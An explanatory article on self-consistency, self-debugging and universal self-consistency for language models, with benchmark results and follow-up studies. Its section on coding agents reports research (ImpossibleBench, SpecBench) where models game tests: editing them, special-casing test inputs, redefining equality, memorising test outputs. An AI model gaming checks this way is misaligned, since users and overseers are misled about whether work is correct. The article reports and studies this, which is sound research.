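# Denny Zhou and Xinyun Chen on self-debugging and universal self-consistency

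## Why let a model answer more than once

Self-debugging and universal self-consistency are two methods for getting better answers from a large language model without retraining it. A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Both methods use extra computation when the model answers. In self-debugging, the model revises code it has written, using the results of running the code, its own explanation of the code, or both. In universal self-consistency, the model writes several answers to one question and then selects the one that agrees best with the others. Denny Zhou and Xinyun Chen, both then at Google, published the two methods with several co-authors in 2023.

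Zhou founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind, according to the Google Research staff profile *Denny Zhou*. Chen finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022. Google Research's *Xinyun Chen* lists program synthesis, the study of how machines can write programs, among Chen's interests. Their self-debugging paper appeared in April 2023 and proposed a way for a model to revise its work. In October they co-published a critique of another approach to revision, which found that models of the time could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In November they proposed universal self-consistency, which involves no revision.

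The background to all three papers is an older and simpler method, self-consistency, which Zhou and other Google researchers published in March 2022.

### Chain of thought, greedy decoding and sampling

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes between a question and its final answer. A model asked to join the last letters of the words "artificial intelligence" may answer at once, or it may first write that the last letter of "artificial" is "l" and the last letter of "intelligence" is "e" before answering "le". In *LLM Reasoning*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, Zhou (2025) cited a theorem that a transformer (the standard design of language models) of constant size can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, by writing on the order of T intermediate tokens. A transformer that must answer directly either needs enormous depth or cannot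 solve the problem at all.

Turning the model's probabilities into text requires choosing a decoding rule. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step, so it produces the same answer each time. Sampling chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. A temperature setting controls how varied the samples are. At temperatures below 1, the most likely tokens are chosen even more often than the model's own probabilities would dictate.

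The choice of decoding rule can determine whether a model's answer is right. In one of Zhou's examples, a child has three apples, the father has two more than the child, and the problem is to find how many they have together. Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer, "5 apples". If the answer starts instead with "I", the second most probable first token, the model works out that the father has five and that three plus five is eight. Three of the five continuations on Zhou's slide end in eight, so the model could already produce the correct reasoning, but greedy decoding missed it.

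### Adding up the paths to an answer

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and returns the final answer that occurs most often. Zhou's lecture derives this rule from elementary probability. Write *q* for the question, *r* for a chain of thought (a "reasoning path") and *a* for a final answer. Greedy decoding looks for the single likeliest piece of text, reasoning and answer together:

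$$\arg\max_{r,\,a} P(r, a \mid q)$$

Strictly, taking the best token at each step does not guarantee the likeliest whole text, but that is what the procedure aims at. The user, however, has no stake in any particular wording of the reasoning. The user wants the likeliest answer, whichever route leads to it:

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

Statisticians call this summing-out marginalization. The two formulas can disagree, and a problem that Zhou uses in the lecture makes it easy to see how. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at two dollars each. How much does she make? The right answer is 18 dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's possible responses have these probabilities:

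| Reasoning path | Final answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, times 2 | 18 | 0.20 |
| 16 − 3 = 13, then 13 − 4 = 9, times 2 | 18 | 0.15 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used, 16 − 7 = 9, times 2 | 18 | 0.10 |
| 16 − 3 = 13 eggs, times 2 (the muffins forgotten) | 26 | 0.25 |
| All other paths, with scattered answers | various | 0.30 |

The most likely single path leaves out the muffins, so a search for the most likely text returns 26. But the correct answer, 18, is more likely overall, because the three paths that lead to it have a total probability of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for 26.

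Nobody can list every reasoning path a model might write, but sampling responses is an easy way to estimate the sum. The probability that a sampled response ends in a given answer is exactly that sum, so the share of responses ending in 18 estimates the total probability of 18. With 40 samples from the table above, we would expect about 18 votes for "18" and 10 for "26", though "26" would come out ahead by chance in roughly one such run in twenty. More samples reduce that risk.

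In *Large Language Model Reasoning*, the recording of the same lecture, Zhou asked the students two questions. The first was whether one should also sample and vote when the model answers directly, with no intermediate steps. Zhou's answer was no, because there is no reasoning path to sum over and one can read the probability of each answer straight from the model. The second was whether one could save effort by asking for five answers in a single response. That does not follow from the derivation either, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones, so counting them no longer estimates the sum.

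### The results of 2022

The mathematics guarantees only that voting finds the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Whether that answer tends to be true is an empirical question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that correct chains of thought, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do. Reasoning can go wrong in many ways, and different mistakes mostly lead to different answers.

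Their best-known test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers gave each model eight worked examples, drew 40 responses per problem, took the most common answer, and averaged the results over ten runs. The baseline was one greedy response to the same prompt.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Self-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
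| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% |

A gain of nearly 18 percentage points, without training or any change to the prompt, was very large for the time. Scores have risen since then. In the 2025 lecture, Zhou said that PaLM 2, PaLM's successor, scored 92% with self-consistency, which leaves little room for improvement on the benchmark.

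The best earlier result on GSM8K was 55%, which OpenAI reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the task and training a verifier, a second model of equal size that judged candidate solutions. With voting, code-davinci-001 reached only 23.4%, and only stronger base models passed 55%. No one in this comparison gave those stronger models a verifier, so the table is not evidence that voting beats a trained verifier. Voting did improve on greedy decoding for every model in the table, and the stronger models gained the most in absolute terms on this benchmark.

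Several side experiments help explain why voting works. In one, Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the whole response. On GSM8K with PaLM, the plain count scored 74.4%, weighting by length-adjusted probability scored 74.1%, and weighting by raw probability scored only 59.9%. Weighting didn't help partly because likely responses already turn up more often in sampling, so it counts their probability twice. The length-adjusted probabilities of different responses were also close together, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions. Agreement among solutions was a much better guide to which were right than the model's probabilities for individual solutions.

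Picking the most probable sampled response also helped much less than voting. Varying the prompt instead of the sampling helped much less as well. With LaMDA, a vote over greedy answers to 40 reorderings of the examples raised the GSM8K score from 17.1% to only 19.2%, while a vote over 40 sampled chains of thought raised it to 27.7%. For voting to help much, the samples have to differ in their reasoning.

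Voting also did nothing in some cases. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero and LaMDA scored 8.2% with both greedy decoding and self-consistency. If a model almost never reaches the right answer, extra samples will not help. If one particular mistake is its most common result, extra samples make that mistake more certain to win the vote. The quality of the reasoning also does not affect the vote. Asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM produced a sampled path that gave the correct answer, no, but supported it with population figures that were somewhat off, and that path still counts as a full vote.

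Sampling 40 answers takes about 40 times as much computation as sampling one. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with five or ten, which achieved most of the gain in most cases.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The size of the majority also indicates how reliable the answer is. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. Zhou said in the lecture that accuracy was close to 100% where more than 80% of the samples agreed. In the invented example above, 18 wins with 45% of the vote, so a cautious user would check it.

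Agreement among samples gives a user an estimate of reliability without access to the correct answers. But its correlation with accuracy was observed on one kind of problem, and if most samples misread a question in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer. When a student at the lecture asked about hard problems where the less popular answer is correct, Zhou acknowledged that this happens and said self-consistency is not perfect.

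### Where counting stops working

Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for GSM8K, where a short script extracts the first number after "The answer is" and the numbers can be compared directly. Wang and colleagues said their method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, although they thought it could be extended to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two responses agree.

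Most of what people ask of language models falls outside that restriction. Zhou gives the example of asking where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. One response names Japan, China and the United Kingdom, another names Japan, China and India, and a third names Japan, China, Saudi Arabia and India. A reader can easily see that the responses overlap, but no two match as strings of text, so a count gives each one vote. Summaries and programs have the same problem, since even two correct programs for the same task may have almost no lines in common.

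When exact counting fails, the extra computation can be used in other ways. Self-consistency uses *voting*, where the model produces many answers and the most common final result is chosen. *Selecting* also starts with many answers, but compares or assesses them to pick one. OpenAI's verifier did this for arithmetic, and in universal self-consistency the model that wrote the answers does it. *Revising*, as in self-debugging, starts with one answer and changes it, perhaps over several rounds. Unlike voting or selecting, revising can produce an answer that was not among the first attempts, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

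How well selecting and revising work depends heavily on where the information about an answer's quality comes from. It can come from external feedback, such as a failed test, an error message, a separately trained verifier, or a person who knows the solution. It can also come from the judgement of the model that wrote the answer. Voting needs neither, because it only counts how often each answer appears. PaLM gave nearly identical probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, an early sign that it might be hard for a model to judge its own work. External feedback is unusually easy to get for code, since a computer can run the program.

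## Repairing code with self-debugging

To fix a failing program, a programmer usually runs it, looks at the output and changes the part that seems responsible. Self-debugging prompts a language model to do the same with its own code. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2024), the final version of the April 2023 paper, Chen, Lin and colleagues gave the model a few worked examples of debugging followed by the new problem, and the model continued the pattern.

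### One round, and four kinds of feedback

A round has up to three steps. First the model writes a program. Then it explains the program, either by describing the code in words or by working through what the code would do. The third step is feedback, which includes a verdict on whether the program is correct. The verdict can come from unit tests (inputs paired with the correct outputs) or from the model's own judgement. If the verdict is "wrong", the feedback goes into the prompt and the model writes a revised program. The process stops when the verdict is "correct" or after ten rounds, though successful repairs mostly took three rounds or fewer.

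One of the paper's examples shows how the types of feedback differ. A C++ function counts the zeros at the end of a factorial by dividing whole numbers and dropping the remainder. The model's Python translation uses Python's ordinary division sign, which keeps the fraction, so for the input 9 it returns 1.8 instead of 1. The model could receive or write any of the following:

- Simple feedback is one sentence, which tells the model that the translation does not do the same thing as the original and asks for a correction.
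- Unit test feedback adds the failed test and the actual result, 1.8.
- Explanation feedback adds a line-by-line description of the code, which the model writes itself. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging, after the practice of explaining code to a rubber duck and noticing the mistake along the way.
- Trace feedback adds a step-by-step account of the program running: *n* is 9, *i* is 5, the count becomes 1.8, and so on. The model imagines this trace, and no computer records it, so the trace itself can contain errors.

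The repair is a single character, because a doubled division sign in Python drops the remainder.

### A database query in three attempts

Explanation matters most when there are no unit tests. In the paper's example, the model has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, to find which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status.

The model's first query matches customers to their orders and keeps every order whose status is "On Road" OR "Shipped". It returns one name, George, which is plausible and gives no sign of an error. But when the model explains the query, it writes that the query finds customers with either status. The question requires both, so the model rejects the query.

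The second attempt replaces OR with AND. Each row describes one order, and no order has two statuses, so the query returns an empty table. The model's explanation identifies the two conditions as mutually exclusive. The third attempt runs one query for each status and joins them with INTERSECT, which keeps only the names that appear in both lists. The model classifies this query as correct, and the process stops.

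### Where the gains came from

Chen and colleagues used three benchmarks. Spider consists of questions like the one above and supplies no unit tests. TransCoder asks for Python translations of 560 C++ functions, with ten unit tests each, and the prompt includes all ten. MBPP has 500 short Python problems with three tests each. The prompt includes one test, and the researchers keep the other two for scoring. The main model was OpenAI's Codex (code-davinci-002), which was also used in the self-consistency experiments.

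The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the two benchmarks with tests, starting from one greedy program per problem. In the second row, an oracle with access to all the test results replaces each wrong program with one fresh sample, without any debugging.

| | Codex, TransCoder | GPT-4, TransCoder | Codex, MBPP | GPT-4, MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
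| One fresh sample if wrong (oracle) | 84.5 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| Simple feedback | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Unit test feedback | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Unit tests and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Unit tests and imagined trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |
| Simple feedback, no execution | 83.4 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 76.0 |
| Explanation, no execution | 83.9 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 76.0 |
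| Imagined trace, no execution | 83.9 | 78.4 | 66.2 | 76.4 |

Even the "simple" feedback in the third row depends on running the code, because the tests determine the verdict. For Codex on TransCoder, the verdict alone adds 8.9 of the 12.1 points gained, the content of the failed tests adds 2.3, and the explanation adds 0.9. GPT-4 gained only 3.6 points from the bare verdict but 11.5 when it could see which test had failed and how. For both models, most of the improvement came from execution feedback, the information obtained by running the program.

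Without execution, Codex reached only 83.9 on TransCoder. On MBPP, simple feedback without execution lowered its score from 61.4 to 57.6, so the model must have spoiled more correct programs than it repaired. (Zhou and Chen's October paper found a similar decline when models revised their reasoning unaided.) When Codex explained the code or imagined a trace, its score instead rose by three to five points. GPT-4 also gained more than three points on MBPP without running code. But Chen and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first programs when they could not run the tests.

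The TransCoder scores need a caveat because the same ten tests guide the repair and determine the score. Debugging cannot lower the score, since a program that passes all ten is left unchanged, and it counts as correct even if it fails on other inputs. The MBPP scores are better evidence because the model has access to only one of the three tests. Codex still gained up to 9.4 points on MBPP and GPT-4 up to 7.8, which would be hard to achieve by fitting the visible test alone.

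### The claims about Spider

Chen and colleagues reported in the abstract that explanation "consistently improves the baseline by 2–3%" on Spider, which holds for Codex. Starting from a query chosen by vote among 32 samples, debugging with explanation raised accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1%. LEVER, which also used Codex, reached 81.9% with a specially trained verifier and 50 samples. The gain from debugging was greatest on the hardest questions, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.9%. Most of the repairs there were small, such as correcting a filter condition or removing duplicate rows.

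Only Codex showed the 2–3 point gain; the other models gained much less. Starting from one greedy query, explanation raised Codex from 77.5% to 80.8%, but GPT-3.5 gained 1.1 points, GPT-4 gained 0.4 and StarCoder, an open model, gained 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 learned less from the worked examples in the prompt because OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions without examples.

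Spider has no unit tests, but the model still has execution results to work from. In the customer example, the database runs the query and the prompt includes the result, "George". The experiments without execution covered only TransCoder and MBPP, so it is unclear how much of Codex's gain on Spider came from execution results and how much from explaining the query.

The abstract's account of how the model finds its mistakes changed during 2023. In the April version of *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, the model could identify them "by explaining the generated code in natural language", without "any feedback on the code correctness or error messages". The October version narrows the excluded feedback to "any human feedback" and adds "investigating the execution results" to the method. Chen and colleagues kept this later wording in the final paper, and it describes the experiments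 more accurately.

### Is repair better than another attempt?

Each repair uses computation that could have produced a new program. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, argued that repair is worthwhile only if it outperforms sampling new programs with the same amount of computation. They counted every program a model wrote, including repairs, and compared the success rate with that of an equal number of independent samples. Either method succeeded if any of its programs passed all the tests.

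By this standard the gains were modest. On APPS, a set of programming problems from introductory to competition level, GPT-4 did best with many initial programs and few repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples, while two initial programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the rate of 22 samples. Weaker models often gained nothing on these problems. Olausson and colleagues concluded that starting from diverse programs helps because one of them is more likely to be close to correct.

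Chen and colleagues' own evidence on compute was more favorable. On Spider, debugging one greedy query matched a vote over 16 samples (80.8% against 80.7%), and debugging after 8 samples beat a vote over 32 (82.5% against 81.3%). These results fit the abstract's claim that self-debugging can match methods that generate over ten times as many programs. On TransCoder, debugging one program beat 5 samples without debugging and came close to 10. On MBPP with Codex, it reached at best 70.8%, below the 72.2% for 10 samples without debugging.

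The two papers differ partly in how much an extra sample helps. Olausson and colleagues had complete tests, so one correct program among 20 was enough. Spider has no tests, and a correct query that appears only once among 32 samples will probably lose the vote. Extra samples are therefore less useful on Spider, which makes repair look better by comparison.

That does not explain TransCoder, where tests were available and repair still did well. One round with full feedback improved Codex by around 12 points, while one fresh sample, even with an oracle, improved it by 4.1. The kind of mistake may be part of the reason, since more than 30% of the successful repairs on TransCoder involved differences between programming languages, like the division sign above. A model that misunderstands such a difference is likely to repeat the mistake in a fresh attempt, whereas a failed test exposes it. However,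 these comparisons count only programs, not the computation needed to write explanations and read longer prompts, so they overstate how much computation repair saves.

Olausson and colleagues also investigated why repair was not more effective. They gave GPT-4 feedback from human programmers on 40 of its failed programs, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's own feedback was obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans. The human feedback sometimes expressed uncertainty, while GPT-4's never did. So the model could often fix a bug once someone had diagnosed it correctly, but it was weaker at making the diagnosis itself.

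### Tests that the model writes itself

Most new code has no tests, and an obvious solution is to have the model write them. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), a group led by Xiancai Chen at Peking University had four models write ten tests per problem and debug their code against them. On HumanEval, a set of fairly easy Python problems, this often lowered their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 94.5% to 87.2% after one round with detailed feedback from its own tests, but rose to 97.0% with the benchmark's correct tests.

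About 89% of the test outputs Claude predicted were correct, but with ten tests per problem, 43% of the test sets contained at least one error. If the model usually solves a problem on its first attempt, a failed test is more likely to mean that the test is wrong than that the program is. On harder problems, the program is more likely to be wrong. GPT-4o's score on medium-difficulty competition problems rose from 33.1% to 41.1% when it was told only whether its program had passed the tests it had written. Giving it detailed test results helped less because they included wrong expected outputs.

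The researchers also tried real execution traces, recording the values of a program's variables as it ran. They showed these to the model without any expected output, so a wrongly predicted output could not mislead it. After one round, all four models improved on the competition problems, but by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. A recorded trace is a more reliable version of the imagined trace from 2023, but the model still has to work out whether the recorded behavior is right.

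Results differ on larger tasks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands in a loop, across 5,000 attempts to fix real issues in open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and created new test files for only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them for 97.6%. Because the models differ in more than how often they write tests, the researchers also changed the prompts to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, which was not statistically significant, but the amount of computing used changed substantially for three of the four models.

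Running code may still be useful to an agent. The study varied only the writing of new test files, and an agent without them can still run a project's existing tests or try out a command. Even the test files that agents wrote were often used to see what the program did, since they contained more statements that print values than statements that check them.

### Training models to use the feedback

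Self-debugging leaves the model unchanged and relies on the prompt. In *RLEF*, a paper from Meta, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that this was often not enough on competition problems. With a budget of three programs, GPT-4o solved 25.3% of the problems when it wrote three independent programs and 24.3% when it revised one program using test results. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gained about one percentage point from revising. These results from newer models support the objection of Olausson and colleagues.

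Gehring and colleagues then trained the Llama model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behavior more likely. The model had up to three attempts at each problem and saw the results of a public set of tests after each failure. Its reward depended on whether the final program passed both the public tests and a private set. The private tests prevented the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback. After training, the model solved 40.1% of the problems when it revised its programs and 30.3% when it wrote three independent ones.

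To check whether the model was using the feedback, the researchers replaced it with test results from an unrelated problem. The trained model then repaired far fewer programs. So the training had taught it to respond to the content of the feedback, and its gain did not come only from having more attempts. Other researchers have since adapted different training methods for this purpose. *MURPHY* (2025), for example, extends GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, to several rounds of execution feedback.

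### The same loop in today's coding agents

Commercial coding agents now routinely run a version of this loop. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to provide a check that the agent can run, such as a set of tests. The agent does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. Without a check, the company warns, the agent stops when the work "looks done", and the user has to find the mistakes. OpenAI's current agent shares the name Codex with the older model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) presents the version that runs on a user's own machine, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes its core as a loop in which a model either calls a tool or replies to the user. The main difference from 2023 is that the agent decides what to run and when, whereas self-debugging followed a fixed sequence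 of steps.

A loop that continues until the tests pass accepts any way of passing them, including cheating. To measure such cheating, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task. In one case, the right answer is 2, but the altered test passes only if the program returns 3. They instructed the models to follow the written task, to stop if the tests were flawed, and not to modify the tests. A program that follows the written task must therefore fail, so every pass is a case of cheating.

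GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects in which one expected value had been changed, but only 2.9% of similar tasks based on short competition problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned its expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. Letting models submit several times with feedback raised their average success rate on the original software tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on a set with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

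Tests can also be correct but too narrow. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and further rounds of work did not reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorized test inputs. Among the worst runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

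Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. An agent that tries to build a working database but fails to make two features work together will show the same gap as one that games the tests. Either way, a user who sees only the visible test results will overestimate the program. TransCoder's scores have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since they come entirely from tests the model has seen.

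In a training course, Anthropic recommends that users save a test before the agent starts on a fix and block the agent from editing it. Zhong and colleagues found that such read-only tests kept legitimate performance high but did not stop models from writing code for particular tests. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but lowered legitimate performance somewhat. The 2023 method ends only when the program seems correct or the rounds run out. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting models stop by reporting that the task was faulty and asking for human help. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

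## Choosing among free-form answers with universal self-consistency

Most of the gains from self-debugging came from running code, which isn't possible with a summary or a list of countries. Universal self-consistency (USC) is meant for answers like these. It works like self-consistency, except that the language model itself replaces the script that counts votes.

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, described a two-step procedure. The model first samples several answers to a question, eight in most of their experiments. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, the numbered answers and an instruction to "select the most consistent response based on majority consensus". The model replies with a number, and the user receives the answer with that number, unchanged. The method requires no training, and the same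 instruction works for arithmetic, code and prose.

### Two examples

One of the paper's examples asks how many three-digit numbers of the form "ab5" are divisible by 3. The digits must add up to a multiple of 3, so *a* + *b* has to be 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 or 16. There are 1, 4, 7, 9, 6 and 3 pairs of digits with those sums, respectively, for a total of 30 numbers.

The paper shows three of the sampled answers. The first reaches 30 and then adds a remark about divisibility by 3. The second overlooks the 5, counts some impossible digits such as 11, and ends with 32. The third lists every pair and reaches 30. A script that took the last number in each answer would extract 3, 32 and 30, and would find no majority. But two of the three answers are 30, and USC relies on the model to recognize this, as a reader would.

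The other example is the coffee question from Zhou's lecture, where no two lists match. Japan and China appear in all three lists, India in two, and the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia in one each. Only "Japan, China, India" consists entirely of countries that also appear in another list. Chen and colleagues reported that the model chose this list, the one whose entries recur most often. The prompt did not explain how to score partly overlapping lists.

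### Results by task

Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2-L, a large version of PaLM 2. They compared USC with greedy decoding, a random pick from the same samples and, where possible, an ordinary vote. The last column of the table gives the score of an oracle that always picks the best of the eight samples.

| Task and model | Greedy | Random pick | Vote | USC | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
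| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 77.8 | – |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 38.0 | 38.1 | – |
| BIRD-SQL, GPT-3.5 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| ARCADE, GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| GovReport, PaLM 2-L | 38.8 | 38.5 | – | 40.2 | 46.1 |
| SummScreen, PaLM 2-L | 30.6 | 30.2 | – | 31.7 | 36.9 |
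| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | – | 67.7 | 93.8 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 | 79.8 | 80.6 | – | 82.5 | 94.9 |

On GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of high school competition problems, USC scored within 0.7 points of a vote without needing a script to extract the answers. BIRD-SQL tests writing database queries, and ARCADE tests writing Python code in data science notebooks. For these two, voting meant running every program, grouping the programs by result and taking one from the largest group. USC scored within 0.2 points of the vote just by comparing the code, although both methods first discarded programs with invalid syntax.

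The remaining tasks have free-form answers, so there is no vote to compare USC with. TruthfulQA has 817 questions testing whether a model answers truthfully. A version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings scored the answers, and USC raised PaLM 2-L's score by 5.6 points over greedy decoding. GovReport asks for summaries of government documents, and SummScreen for recaps of television episodes. The table gives their ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. USC gained 1.4 points on GovReport and 1.1 on SummScreen. These gains look less secure under BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording, because there USC gained only 0.1 points on GovReport and lost 0.4 on SummScreen.

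Earlier work had found that a model judging several answers can be biased toward certain positions in the list, so Chen and colleagues repeated the selection with the answers in five random orders. PaLM 2-L averaged 89.7% on GSM8K and 37.3% on MATH, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2 points. The order therefore had little effect on the overall scores, though the model may still have chosen different answers on individual questions.

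The number of samples mattered more. Scores on TruthfulQA and BIRD-SQL kept rising with more samples, but scores on SummScreen leveled off after five. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when the model compared 16 answers instead of 8, and its choices matched the majority answer less often. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model handled long prompts poorly and counted imperfectly. They recommended about eight samples.

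### Is agreement easier to judge than correctness?

The premise of USC is that a model can identify which answers agree even when it cannot identify which are correct. As evidence, Chen and colleagues reported that USC's choice matched the majority answer more often than it was correct on GSM8K and MATH.

However, a random pick would pass the same test. On any question, the most common answer appears in at least as many samples as the correct answer does, so a random pick will match the majority at least as often as it is right, and more often if the majority is sometimes wrong. On GSM8K, a random pick from PaLM 2-L's samples was right 82.9% of the time, so it must have matched the majority at least that often.

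The accuracy scores are better evidence for the premise. On GSM8K, majority voting beat a random pick by 7.5 points, and USC beat a random pick by 7.3. On MATH, the margins were 9.9 and 9.4. PaLM 2-L is very unlikely to have come so close to majority voting without finding the majority answer on most questions, unless it was recognizing correct answers directly. The October 2023 paper gives reason to doubt that it was.

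Oh and Lee (2026) made the missing comparison with newer models in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*. They drew ten samples per question on seven benchmarks and measured how often each method chose an answer from the majority. For tasks with long answers, they used GPT-4.1 to identify the majority. The table shows the averages, including those for their own method, latent self-consistency.

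| Model | Random pick | USC | Latent self-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 79.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 84.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 90.1% | 97.3% |

USC did only slightly better than chance, covering between an eighth and a little over a quarter of the distance from a random pick to a perfect match. On six benchmarks with short answers, this lowered the smallest Llama model's average accuracy to 67.7%, from 72.2% with an ordinary vote. The 70B model did almost as well with USC (82.5%) as with a vote (82.7%). I take this as partial support for the premise. Some models judge agreement well enough to replace a vote, but the 2023 results do not carry over to every model.

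### The most consistent answer may not be the best

Even if a model judged agreement perfectly, it would find only the most typical answer. For summaries, Chen and colleagues changed one word of the instruction, asking for the most "detailed" response instead of the most "consistent" one. ROUGE-1 rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on GovReport and from 31.7 to 33.0 on SummScreen. Some of this gain may reflect length, because a fuller summary has more chances to share words with the reference. BERTScore rose by 0.4 points on GovReport and did not rise on SummScreen. Still, the new wording improved ROUGE-1 on GovReport by more than USC had improved it over greedy decoding.

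The oracle scores show how much accuracy a better choice could add. On MATH, PaLM 2-L scored 30.8% with greedy decoding and 57.2% when an oracle chose among its eight samples. USC scored 37.4%, closing a quarter of that gap. An exact vote closes only slightly more, so most of the shortfall comes from using agreement as the criterion. On many problems, the model produced the right answer at least once, but only in a minority of its samples.

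Choosing among samples, like voting on them, helps only if they differ, and samples for open-ended questions often barely differ. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, grouped the answers of small models by meaning. With Qwen2.5-3B, the largest group typically held 97% of the samples for an open-ended prompt. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", the model opened all 64 answers with the same framing and varied only the factors it listed. USC improved quality by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale with 8 samples, but gave no improvement with 64. Raising the sampling temperature made the answers more varied, but it lowered their quality by more than choosing among them could recover.

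Ahmed and Elafifi also found no benefit from USC on math, but that result is weaker because they cut each candidate to 800 characters, which can remove the final answer from a long solution. They tried longer candidates only on the open-ended prompts.

### Cheaper ways to measure agreement

Chen and colleagues acknowledged three practical limits. All the answers must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Unlike an ordinary vote, USC gives no measure of confidence. It also needs an extra call to the model, although the reply is short. Oh and Lee found that, compared with generating ten answers alone, USC added 7% to 18% to the running time and 8% to 20% to memory use, depending on the model.

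Latent self-consistency avoids the second prompt. It appends six special tokens to each finished answer and uses the model's internal representation of those tokens, a list of numbers, as a summary of the answer. Oh and Lee trained only these tokens, so that answers with the same conclusion would have similar numbers. The method returns the answer most similar to the others. It added at most 0.9% to the running time, and its similarity scores provide a measure of confidence.

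Latent self-consistency beat USC by 4.6 points on short answers with Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 0.1 with the 70B model. On long answers its average advantage was only 0.2 to 0.8 points, even though it matched the majority much better. On TruthfulQA with the 70B model, it chose a majority answer 94.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for USC, but USC's choices were more often truthful (50.6% against 48.8%).

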